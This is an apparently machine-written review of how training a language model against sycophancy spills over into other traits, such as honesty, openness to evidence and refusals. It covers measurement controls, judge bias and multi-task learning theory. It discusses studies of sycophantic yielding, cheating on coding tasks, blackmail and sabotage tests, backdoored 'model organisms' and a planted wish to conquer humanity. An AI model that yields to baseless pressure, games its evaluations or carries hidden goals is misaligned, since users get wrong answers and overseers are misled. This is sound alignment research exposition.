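# When training away one misbehavior improves or harms related traits in language models

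## Side effects of training away a misbehavior, and how they are measured

Developers usually correct a fault in a large language model with more training, either by showing the model examples of better behavior or by rewarding better behavior when it occurs. This training rarely affects only the fault. All of a model's behaviors depend on the same large set of numbers, so changing those numbers to remove flattery can also change how honest the model is or how readily it refuses dangerous requests. Some of these side effects are helpful, and others are harmful.

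Training a model against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with, deferring to or praising a user more than the facts warrant, can have good or bad side effects. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly gives Brendan Canty's occupation as musician, then changes its answer to poet when the user objects without giving a reason. A model trained to stop doing this may rely more on the facts it has learned, which might make it more truthful elsewhere too. Or it may resist correction in general, and keep a wrong answer even when the user shows it an encyclopedia entry. A test made up entirely of baseless objections gives both models the same score. The paper calls changing an answer without good reason unsupported yielding and changing it in response to good evidence rational updating, and reports that training against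 the first often weakened the second.

Tests should measure both sycophancy and responsiveness to evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) starts with questions that a model already answers correctly, then adds pressure from the user, a passage supporting a different answer, or both. When both are present, the user and the passage support different wrong answers, so the model's response shows whether it kept its original answer, gave in to the user or followed the passage.

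### What fine-tuning changes

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside it. A first, very long stage of training sets them by having the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples or rewards to change how the model behaves. Each step adjusts the parameters slightly to make the wanted output more probable. Fine-tuning can take very little data. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) shifted many traits with 50 example responses per trait.

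*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists three usual training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses piece by piece. It also learns features that the examples were not meant to teach, such as a refusal's politeness, length and layout.

Preference optimization, usually direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model (*Large Language Models*, 2026). This also reinforces any other traits that distinguish the better response from the worse one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3, an openly documented model, more than doubled after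 the DPO stage. Its experiments with 15 pairs of "teacher" models point to a cause. The more sycophantic the teacher that wrote the preferred responses was, relative to the one that wrote the rejected responses, the more sycophantic the student model became.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A common version, GRPO, samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses that scored above the average more likely and the rest less likely. The side effects of RL depend on which traits the scorer rewards, intentionally or not.

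### Traits, spillover and two separate questions

In this literature, a trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as honesty or sycophancy. Spillover is the change in one trait caused by training that targeted another. It is called positive transfer if the untargeted trait improves, and interference (or "negative transfer" in machine-learning papers) if the trait gets worse. Deciding which has occurred requires a judgment about what counts as better, since a model that sounds more certain after training has improved only if it was too hesitant before.

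The boundaries between traits are also partly a choice. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found different steering directions for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true claims and praising the user. A steering direction is a direction in a model's internal activations that can be added or subtracted to strengthen or weaken a behavior. The researchers could adjust each behavior this way with little effect on the others. Training a model to stop agreeing with false claims may therefore leave its flattery intact, and a single "sycophancy score" could hide that.

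Whether a repair carries over to new situations, including those unlike the training examples (out of distribution), is a separate question from whether it changes other traits (spillover), though people often confuse the two. *Pressure, What Pressure?*, a 2026 study of an RL repair for sycophancy across five models, reports that sycophancy fell by 15 to 17 percentage points when the user suggested an answer in advance, but by only 0 to 4 points when the user asked "Are you sure?" afterwards. These results show uneven carry-over within one trait. Finding out whether the same models also became ruder or more honest takes different tests.

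Some experiments change both the subject matter and the misbehavior between training and testing. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded good behavior in health conversations and then tested whether this reduced cheating on coding tasks. An improvement could mean that an honest habit carried over to a new domain, that a different trait changed, or some of each.

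### Scoring before and after, against a control

Hunter and colleagues made the most systematic measurement. They wrote at least 100 test questions for each of 24 traits, among them sycophancy, cooperation and power-seeking, and had another language model score every response from 0 to 100. They then trained a model towards one trait, scored it on all 24, and repeated this for each trait. They removed questions that tended to measure more than one trait, because these would show spillover even if only one trait had changed. They also dropped 24 of 240 runs in which the trained trait had barely changed. In the remaining runs, untargeted traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one.

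Even a careful before-and-after comparison cannot by itself show that training away a misbehavior caused a change in another trait, because almost any fine-tuning changes some traits. Change that occurs whichever trait the fine-tuning targets is called drift. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how often models favored particular animals during training on data that contained no such preference. Some animals' probabilities rose and others fell, with larger changes for animals that started with higher probabilities. Hunter and colleagues trained models on data meant to teach "nothing in particular", and one of the models still showed less concern for the user.

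To control for this, the researcher gives a second copy of the original model the same amount of other training and compares the two copies. The scores below are invented.

| Trait (0–100) | Before | After training against sycophancy | After equal unrelated training | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 60 | 25 | 58 | −33 |
| Honesty | 70 | 77 | 71 | +6 |
| Accepting good evidence | 65 | 52 | 66 | −14 |
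| Care for the user | 80 | 71 | 72 | −1 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 85 | 85 | 78 | +7 |

Care for the user fell nine points after the sycophancy training, but it also fell eight points in the control copy, which received only unrelated training, so most of the loss can't be attributed to the sycophancy training itself. Refusals barely changed after the sycophancy training but fell seven points in the control copy, so the sycophancy training somehow prevented that loss. The loss of willingness to accept evidence remains after comparison with the control, and it is real interference if repeated runs agree. A gap of one point, or even six, could easily be chance if each model was trained only once, as in most of the grid that Hunter and colleagues built. The raw change still matters to anyone who uses the repaired model, because it includes the drift that even unrelated training causes.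 Hunter and colleagues' spillover figures are raw changes measured from the untrained model, so they include this drift.

Controls differ in what they rule out. Jagadeesh and colleagues gave two models identical data for 95% of the training computation and swapped only the remaining 5%, which isolates the effect of the swapped data well. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares anti-sycophancy DPO with a sham version that has the same number of updates but no coherent preference to learn. This rules out the possibility that any DPO would have produced the effect, but not the possibility that teaching any coherent preference would have.

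This requires a control that teaches a neighboring habit. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a fictitious character who loves quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. When they later fine-tuned the model to show an interest in quantum mechanics, it also began to talk of conquest. Fine-tuning it in the same way to show an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence mostly did not have this effect. Across three such characters, the habit left out of fine-tuning appeared in 49% to 93% of responses after the matching fine-tuning and in at most 10% after fine-tuning on a neighboring habit.

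### Model judges and the ends of the scale

A model's answers to questions about its own traits are poor evidence of how it behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) instructed models to adopt an agreeable persona. The models' questionnaire answers became much more agreeable, but their sycophancy in an actual task hardly changed. Researchers therefore score behavior, although questionnaires would take less work. Because a grid of traits can require hundreds of thousands of scores, they mostly use another language model, called the judge, to do the scoring.

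Model judges have biases that can affect these measurements. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared model judges with 151 human raters and found moderate agreement, with an average correlation of 0.51. The judges' ratings of padding in the answers had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Training that shortens responses could therefore shift a judge's scores for reasons unrelated to the trait being measured. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges, unlike human raters, give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. This is a problem for measuring honesty, because a model that has learned to admit doubt might lose points for it.

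Using a second judge helps somewhat. When Hunter and colleagues rescored 1,200 responses with a judge from another company, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.92, though it was as low as 0.69 for individual traits. A rank correlation can be high even when one judge consistently gives lower scores. Judges may also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

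A judge model's grades are less reliable when the same judge also supplies the reward in training, since the trained model may learn to score well with that judge in particular. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, checked for this by having three other models grade the responses. For a model repaired with SFT, the rate of misaligned responses was about 4%, 8% or 12% depending on the grader. But all three graders ranked the repair methods in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

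A model that scores 98 out of 100 on honesty has almost no room to improve, so a real benefit may look like no effect. This is called a ceiling effect, and the same problem near zero is called a floor effect. Hunter and colleagues convert each score *s* to ln((*s* + 0.5) / (100.5 − *s*)), which stretches both ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 60 becomes 0.40 on the converted scale, and a rise from 88 to 98 becomes 1.72. They then divide by the typical variation in each trait so that traits can be compared. The conversion cannot recover differences that the judge's scores did not capture. In experiments by Hahm and colleagues, the wish to conquer humanity scored 0% before the quantum-mechanics training, the same as in a model that had never been given the documents. Only one of the two models later developed it.

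### Why a test score can improve when the trait does not

A model can learn to do well on a benchmark's fixed set of questions in more than one way. If every user in a sycophancy test is wrong, a model that always disagrees gets full marks. For this reason, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* balances its training pairs across both directions of opinion.

The training may also resemble the test too closely. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude models on fictional dilemmas much like those in a test for blackmail and sabotage. Misbehavior on the test fell, but scores on separate automated audits did not improve. The test no longer detects a problem that is still there, so the developer is worse informed than before.

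Later training can also weaken a repair. He et al. first trained a model to copy wrong hints planted in multiple-choice questions, which it then did 70% of the time. SFT reduced this rate to 6%. Further training on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples unrelated to hints raised the rate to 11%. After training on 2,000 examples of the original fault, the rate was 36%.

### Training a fault in and training it out

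He et al. had to implant a fault in their model before they could train it away. Researchers call a model with a deliberately implanted fault a model organism, and they like using one because they know exactly what is wrong with it and when the fault began. Much of the evidence on spillover comes from this kind of training, which increases a trait. Of the 237 successful runs that Hunter et al. analyzed, 216 raised a trait and 21 lowered one.

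Even if implanting a fault damages honesty, removing the fault may not restore it. Implanting a fault can undo some of the developer's earlier training, which may harm other traits for reasons that have little to do with the fault itself. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 released models that others had trained with SFT to follow hidden decision rules. Their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. A developer removing a naturally occurring fault starts from an intact model. The fault may be mild, which would leave less to remove and less room for related traits to improve.

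Hunter and colleagues tested a related shortcut, which was whether the effect of training trait B on trait A predicts the effect of training A on B. If it does, a researcher could implant a fault, see which good traits suffer, and then train those traits to reduce the fault. The two effects had a correlation of 0.56 with GRPO, making one a fair guide to the other, but only 0.18 with SFT, which is too weak to be of much use. The test swaps two traits rather than reversing the training of one, so it bears only indirectly on what happens when a developer trains a fault out. Direct evidence has to come from training in the good direction. Jagadeesh and colleagues designed their experiment to do this because the broad generalization found in earlier studies was towards misalignment.

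## What multi-task learning theory predicts

Multi-task learning means training one model to do several tasks. Each task has its own loss, a number that falls as the model's outputs get closer to the target outputs in the training examples. If a trait counts as a task in this sense, spillover depends mostly on how closely the direction in which training on one trait moves the parameters matches the direction that would lower the other trait's loss.

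### The first-order rule

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. A training step against fault A moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way, by −η g_A, where g_A is the gradient of A's loss and η sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss on trait B then changes by about

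−η g_A·g_B

The dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

For example, a model with two parameters might take one training step on trait A alone, with step size η = 0.1 and gradient g_A = (1, 0). If trait B has gradient g_B = (0.6, 0.8), its inner product with g_A is 0.6, and the step lowers B's loss by 0.06. If a third trait, C, has gradient g_C = (−0.5, 0.87), the inner product is −0.5, and the step raises C's loss by 0.05.

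Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, define transfer and interference between two training examples by the sign of this product. They note that both depend on shared parameters. If A's gradient is zero wherever B's is not, the product is zero, and the step neither helps nor harms B. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) applies the same idea to language models by arranging the inner products for all pairs of examples in a matrix. If every entry off the diagonal were zero, training on one example could not damage another, but in language models these entries are rarely all zero.

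The rule uses slopes at the starting point, so its predictions can become wrong as the parameters move and the slopes change. Suppose g_A stays at (1, 0) but B's loss has a curvature of 1 in that direction. After the parameters have moved a distance *s*, B's loss has changed by −0.6*s* + 0.5*s*², not by the −0.6*s* that the starting slope predicts. With steps of 0.1, B's loss falls for six steps, then rises, returning to its starting value after twelve steps and exceeding it from then on.

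How far a model can move before this matters has to be measured. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) reports an approximation error within 3.5% for models whose weights had moved by up to 10% from their starting point, and on two datasets 94% of the fine-tuned models stayed within that distance. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) found errors below 1% for Llama and GPT-J models with up to 34 billion parameters, fine-tuned with methods such as LoRA, which freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) states that such results require the model to stay in the "kernel regime", where it changes so little that its outputs respond almost linearly to its parameters. Light fine-tuning often meets this condition,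 at least on the classification tasks and other benchmarks in these studies, but long training may not.

### Training on two tasks at once

The first-order rule describes a single training step. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) studies where training ends up, using a linear model. Each task *i* has inputs X_i, with one row per example, and correct answers y_i. A matrix S with *r* columns, shared by all tasks, transforms the inputs, and a task-specific vector a_i with *r* entries turns the result into a prediction. Training chooses S and all the a_i to minimize the sum of ‖X_i S a_i − y_i‖² over the tasks. Transfer from a source task to a target task is positive if training on both gives better results on the target's validation data than training on the target alone, and negative if it gives worse ones.

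The number of columns *r* is the capacity of the shared part. Each task needs only one direction, the solution θ_i it would reach if trained alone. Wu and colleagues prove that with *k* tasks and *r* ≥ *k*, the shared matrix can hold every solution separately, so no task has to affect another. With fewer columns, the tasks have to compromise. In one of their examples, *k* tasks have solutions at right angles to each other, and the best joint model has a total error of *k* − *r*. Ten such tasks with seven columns would have a total error of 3, while ten separate models would have none.

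A shared module can also be too large, in which case a task with few examples gets no help from the others. In an experiment with six text-classification tasks, the best shared module had a size of 100, while the best sizes for six separate models added up to 1,205. Sharing raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 85.1%, but it lowered accuracy at sorting questions by type from 85.7% to 78.7%, a clear case of negative transfer.

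When capacity is limited, the two tasks' solutions need to be similar. With *r* = 1, the tasks must share a single direction, which each task can scale or flip with its own multiplier. Similarity is therefore measured by the absolute value of cos(θ₁, θ₂), so two exactly opposite solutions can share the module as easily as two identical ones.

Similar solutions don't guarantee positive transfer if the tasks' inputs differ. Wu and colleagues simulated tasks whose solutions had a cosine similarity of 0.96 and whose inputs varied far more in some directions than in others. When the source and target inputs varied most in the same directions, transfer was positive. When they varied most in different directions, a small amount of source data hurt performance on the target, and transfer became positive only with many more source examples. Small errors in directions where the source inputs barely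 vary have little effect on the source task but can cause large errors on the target. A related bound from domain adaptation theory applies to models that receive new kinds of input after training.

The covariance matrix of a task's inputs, X_iᵀX_i, describes the directions in which they vary. Wu and colleagues tried to align these matrices across tasks by giving each task a small extra matrix that transforms its inputs before they reach the shared module. This raised the average score of BERT, an early language model, by 2.35% on five language-understanding tasks. Pilault, El hattami and Pal (2020), in *Conditionally Adaptive Multi-Task Learning*, built a similar component into BERT. Covariance similarity rose for all nine tasks they measured, and performance rose for seven. Their model had several other new components, so better alignment may explain only part of the gain.

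Wu and colleagues' main theorem gives a sufficient condition for positive transfer. Let *c* = κ sin(θ₁, θ₂), where κ is the condition number of the target's inputs, a measure of how unevenly they vary across directions. If *c* is at most 1/3 and the source task has enough examples, the relative error in the target's solution is at most

6*c* + (1 / (1 − 3*c*)) × (size of the target's noise / size of its signal)

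The number of source examples needed grows with the fourth power of κ and with 1/*c*⁴. For perfectly even inputs (κ = 1) and solutions one degree apart, the first term is about 0.10, or a 10% error. At a cosine of 0.96, as in the simulation, the solutions are 16 degrees apart and the first term is at least 1.68, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. The simulation still showed positive transfer there, so the condition is much stricter than necessary. Even a low error is an improvement only if the target would have done worse alone, which is most likely when it has little data.

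The theorem has no counterpart for when transfer must be negative. The evidence for harm comes from the simulations and from the cases with too little capacity. A follow-up, *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers* (2020), derives exact error formulas that reproduce both positive and negative transfer, but leaves open the general case where both inputs and solutions differ arbitrarily.

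### Training on one task after another

In Wu and colleagues' model, the training data includes examples of both tasks. A developer who trains away a fault often has examples for that fault only, and the other traits come from earlier training. This situation is closer to continual learning, in which a model learns tasks in sequence and may lose earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

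Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, studied how a network learns one task after another, using artificial tasks whose similarity they could set exactly. A "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of one "teacher" network, then those of another. Each teacher has fixed, random weights. In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit, a node that responds to one direction in the input, and the student has two, so it can learn both tasks perfectly. The student keeps its input weights when the task changes but uses separate output weights for each teacher. Similarity is the cosine V between the two teachers' input weights, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

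Forgetting is the rise in the student's error on the first task after the switch. Lee, Goldt and Saxe derived equations for how forgetting changes during training, which closely matched simulations with 10,000 inputs. Forgetting was worst when the two teachers were partly similar, even though the student had enough capacity to learn both tasks. When the teachers were unrelated the student forgot little, and when they were identical it forgot quickly at first and then mostly recovered.

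*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) explains why the student network forgets most when the two tasks are partly alike. After the first task, one of the student's hidden units has specialized in it and the other is almost idle. If the second task is unrelated, the specialized unit is of little use, so training mostly uses the idle one and leaves the first task intact. If the second task is identical, training reuses the specialized unit, which hardly has to change. If the tasks are partly alike, the specialized unit is useful but points in slightly the wrong direction. Training then turns it towards the second task, which damages performance on the first, and uses the idle unit for whatever is still missing.

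The same pattern appears in linear regression, where it has an exact formula. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) considers two tasks with an angle θ between the directions covered by their inputs. After the model has learned each task once, average forgetting is at most

½ cos²θ (1 − cos²θ)

This is zero at 0° and 90° and reaches its maximum of 0.125 at 45°. If training alternates between the two tasks ten times, the maximum drops to about 0.009 and moves to about 13°, so very similar tasks are then the slowest to separate.

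The level of task similarity that causes the most forgetting depends on how many parameters the model has. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a second task made by randomly rotating a fraction α of the dimensions of the first task's inputs. For a model with far more parameters than it needs, worst-case forgetting is α²(1 − α)², which is highest when half of the dimensions change. For a model with barely enough parameters, it is 2α, so the least similar tasks interfere most. Small image classifiers behaved in roughly this way. Forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity in networks with 400 units per layer, but with 20 units, dissimilar tasks caused about as much forgetting as intermediate ones.

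The effect of similarity can also change during training. In Lee, Goldt and Saxe's experiments, more similar tasks gave the student a faster start on the second task, but over long training only students with nearly unrelated tasks mastered it. The effect also depends on whether the tasks share similar features, which the network detects, or similar readouts, which combine those features into an output. Forgetting just after the switch was fastest when the readouts were similar, but similar features did not have the same effect.

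### Sycophancy and openness to correction

Resisting a baseless objection and accepting a well-founded one are similar tasks, because both start with a user who disagrees. A small linear model shows how training on the first can damage the second. Its inputs are two features of each message, whether the user disagrees and whether the message contains evidence. A baseless objection is then (1, 0) and an objection with evidence is (1, 1). The model's score is a weighted sum of the two features. A score of 1 means the model changes its answer, and a score of 0 means it keeps its answer.

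Suppose the model first learns to change its answer when an objection comes with evidence, and a developer then trains it to ignore baseless objections. Each stage makes the smallest change to the weights that fits its own example. The last two rows repeat these stages.

| Stage of training | Weight on disagreement | Weight on evidence | Score for baseless objection | Score for objection with evidence |
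|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ignore baseless objections | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Accept evidence again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Ignore baseless objections again | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

After the first stage, the model is somewhat sycophantic because it has learned to respond partly to the disagreement itself. The second stage removes this response completely, along with half of the model's willingness to accept good evidence. The two behaviors are compatible in principle, since a weight of 0 on disagreement and 1 on evidence would satisfy both, and repeatedly alternating the stages moves the model towards those weights. The damage occurs because the developer's examples never contain evidence, so training on them can't teach the model to give evidence more weight. The two kinds of message are also at 45° to each other, the angle at which the linear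 formula gives the highest worst-case forgetting.

Adding objections with good evidence to the training data would remedy this, because the model would have to learn to distinguish them from objections without good evidence. In the example, the score for evidence that arrives without disagreement, (0, 1), stays at 0.5 throughout the second stage. This suggests that giving the model a relevant passage would reveal no harm unless the user cited the passage in an objection, in which case the test would find a lot.

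This account would predict Ma and colleagues' finding that training against unsupported yielding often weakened rational updating. The finding is not strong evidence for the account, because a model that had simply learned to change its answers less often would show the same pattern. The intermediate-similarity result comes from linear models and small networks, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the angle between two traits in a language model.

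### Gradient projection

If a developer can compute the gradient for a trait worth protecting, the first-order rule suggests a direct fix, which is to remove the part of the training step that would harm it. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call their version PCGrad. When g_A·g_C is negative, it replaces g_A with

g_A − (g_A·g_C / ‖g_C‖²) g_C

and leaves g_A alone otherwise. In the two-parameter example, g_A·g_C is −0.5 and ‖g_C‖² is about 1.01, so the projected gradient is (0.75, 0.43). It is at right angles to g_C. A step of 0.1 now leaves C's loss unchanged to first order, and it lowers A's loss by 0.075 instead of 0.1. That is the price of protecting C.

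Trait B happens to benefit, since its loss now falls by 0.08 rather than 0.06. If g_B were (0.6, −0.8) instead, the original step would still lower B's loss by 0.06, but the projected step would lower it by only 0.01. Projection protects the traits on the developer's list, but it could help or harm the others.

The projected gradient equals g_A plus about half of g_C, so projection adds just enough training on C to cancel the expected harm. Mixing some examples of C into the training data would have much the same effect. For either method, the developer needs to know in advance that C is at risk and have examples of it.

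Yu and colleagues, who designed PCGrad for training on several tasks at once, argue that conflicting gradients do damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply. A large step then helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the other more. Conflict alone is not harmful, because the sum of the gradients still points towards a lower total loss. PCGrad improved results by more than 30 percentage points on some multi-task RL problems.

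Later work disputes how much of this benefit comes from removing conflict. PCGrad projects each gradient against the other and adds the results. For g_A and g_C, which are almost equally long, this gives 1.5 times their ordinary sum, so the model takes a longer step in the same direction. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the tasks' losses from step to step, and argues for simply adding the losses. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear overall objective and that, with more than two tasks, it works well only if the order of the projections is random. These criticisms matter less to a developer who trains on a single fault, because no other part of the training counteracts the harm to C.

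### How much of this holds for large language models

When two tasks rely on the same parts of a language model, training on one does seem able to help or harm the other. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the components that mattered for each of two tasks. Fine-tuning on one task tended to damage the other more when they had more components in common. To test whether the overlap caused the damage, the researchers froze the shared components and fine-tuned the rest. In every combination of model and tasks, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. But when both tasks involved judging the sentiment of reviews, fine-tuning on one improved the other in all four models, so overlap alone does not determine whether the effect is good or bad.

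The prediction about capacity holds only in a weaker form. Language models have vastly more parameters than traits, so on Wu and colleagues' account they could keep every trait separate, but the spillover that Hunter and colleagues measured shows that they do not. Greater capacity does appear to reduce interference. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), the gradient from ordinary text overlapped with the gradient for a newly added task in a model with 20 million parameters, but hardly at all in one with a billion.

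Two other assumptions do not hold for language models. Wu and colleagues and Lee, Goldt and Saxe give each task its own output weights and always specify which task the model is doing. A language model uses the same output weights for every task and must infer from the prompt whether an objection deserves a change of answer. Opposite solutions are harmless in Wu and colleagues' model because each task's output weights can flip the sign, but in a language model they would conflict directly if the prompts looked alike.

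A single inner product for the whole model can also be misleading. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) describes an RL run in which mathematics performance dropped even though the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed nearly at right angles overall. Commonly used optimizers also rescale the gradient separately for each parameter, so the actual step may point in a rather different direction from −g_A, and its inner product with g_B can even have the opposite sign.

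The theory predicts changes in training loss, which can differ from changes in a trait score. Its first-order rule is symmetric, because g_A·g_B equals g_B·g_A, so a small step on A should affect B as much as an equal step on B affects A. Hunter and colleagues' comparison of paired effects is a rough test of this, and the effects matched far better with GRPO than with SFT. This may be because GRPO can reward the trait itself, whereas SFT also teaches incidental features of the example responses. If so, an SFT gradient would reflect the example texts as much as the trait, and predictions of side effects based on it would partly reflect the examples' style.

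## Training against sycophancy and the ability to accept good evidence

Early attempts to train sycophancy out of language models suggested that doing so had few side effects. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) worked with Google's Flan-PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters. They took labeled examples from 17 public language datasets and turned each into a claim that was plainly true or false, such as "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added an invented professor who either agreed or disagreed with the claim. The correct reply depended only on whether the claim was true, so a model had to ignore the professor's opinion to do well.

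Before training, the researchers removed every claim that the model misjudged when the prompt contained no user opinion. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct replies look random to it, and training on them teaches it to guess. One 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after training on unfiltered data but was almost always right after training on filtered data.

On survey questions with no correct answer, the trained models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often. Wei and colleagues also tested false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The original models rejected these sums when asked neutrally but accepted them when the user did. After training, all the models rejected them nearly every time, whatever the user thought, except the smallest (8 billion parameters), which accepted every one. Training did not lower scores on two broad tests of knowledge and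 reasoning.

But all the sums were false, so they could not show whether the models had learned to disagree with every claim. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and tried true sums, but the models could not reliably recognize those as true even without a user's opinion. Blanket disagreement is unlikely here because the training data included true claims. The professor never gave a reason, which is a more serious omission. The data trained the models to treat a user's view as irrelevant to the truth, which is appropriate for bare opinions but not for arguments and sources. Consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a biasing cue, relies on a similar rule.

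*Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, a research post from the same summer of 2023, suggested that reducing sycophancy might even make a model more truthful. The researcher ran Llama-2-7B, before any fine-tuning, on 5,000 pairs of texts in which a user stated an opinion. The two texts in each pair differed only in whether the final answer matched that opinion. The researcher used the average difference in the model's activations between the paired texts as a steering direction for sycophancy.

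Adding this direction lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and subtracting it raised the score. For example, with the direction added, the model answered that being hit by a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill you, and with it subtracted, the model answered that you would be fine. *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, a follow-up, reports that adding such a direction to the chat version of the model also made it more sycophantic and less accurate.

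The TruthfulQA questions don't include a user's stated belief, so the gain there was more than a reduction in deference. But they test only what a model has already learned, not whether it still accepts correction. Steering experiments also need a comparison with random directions. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) found that steering Qwen 3 32B in random directions reduced sycophancy on average, so part of a steering effect can come from the disturbance itself rather than the chosen direction.

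### Measuring both kinds of changed answer

The test that Ma and colleagues designed has two turns. The model first answers a question on its own. If the answer is right, the user names a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. If the answer is wrong, the user supplies a note that supports the right one. The researchers present the note in two ways, either labeled as a reference note or introduced with "I think", as though it were the user's own claim. They then calculate two rates:

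- yielding rate = right answers that become wrong under pressure ÷ all right first answers
- updating rate = wrong answers that become right after evidence ÷ all wrong first answers

A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. It yields on 42 of the 60 (70%) and corrects 24 of the 40 (60%), rates close to the averages for Llama-3.1-8B before any intervention. Two developers then each train a copy of the model against sycophancy, and one copy becomes stubborn while the other becomes selective.

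| Model | Right answers kept (of 60) | Wrong answers corrected (of 40) | Right at the end (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| Stubborn | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Selective | 54 | 24 | 78 |

Both trained copies yield on 6 of the 60, but the selective copy ends with 16 more right answers.

The stubborn copy does better than the original in this example only because users object to every right answer. If they object to a fraction *p* of the right answers and still supply evidence against every wrong one, the original ends with 84 − 42*p* right answers and the stubborn copy with 68 − 6*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.44. Below that, the training makes the model less accurate overall, even though it cuts the yielding rate from 70% to 10%.

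### What training did to the two rates

Ma and colleagues tested four small open models on TruthfulQA and three other datasets. PopQA contains questions about little-known people and things, with the opening of a Wikipedia article as evidence. EX-FEVER contains claims to judge as true or false, and AQuA contains algebra problems with worked solutions as evidence. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B gave up 50% to 74% of their right answers on average, and Qwen3-8B gave up 17%. All four models changed their answers less often when the note began with "I think".

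The researchers built preference pairs for DPO from each model's own earlier responses. In anti-pressure pairs, the preferred response kept a right answer when the user objected. In updating pairs, it accepted evidence. They trained each model on each kind separately and on both together, which they call joint training. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B's rates on held-out questions changed, in percentage points. Each updating cell lists the result for the reference note first, then the "I think" version.

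| Dataset | Yielding, anti-pressure data | Updating, anti-pressure data | Yielding, joint data | Updating, joint data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 / +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 / +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 / +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3 / −0.2 |

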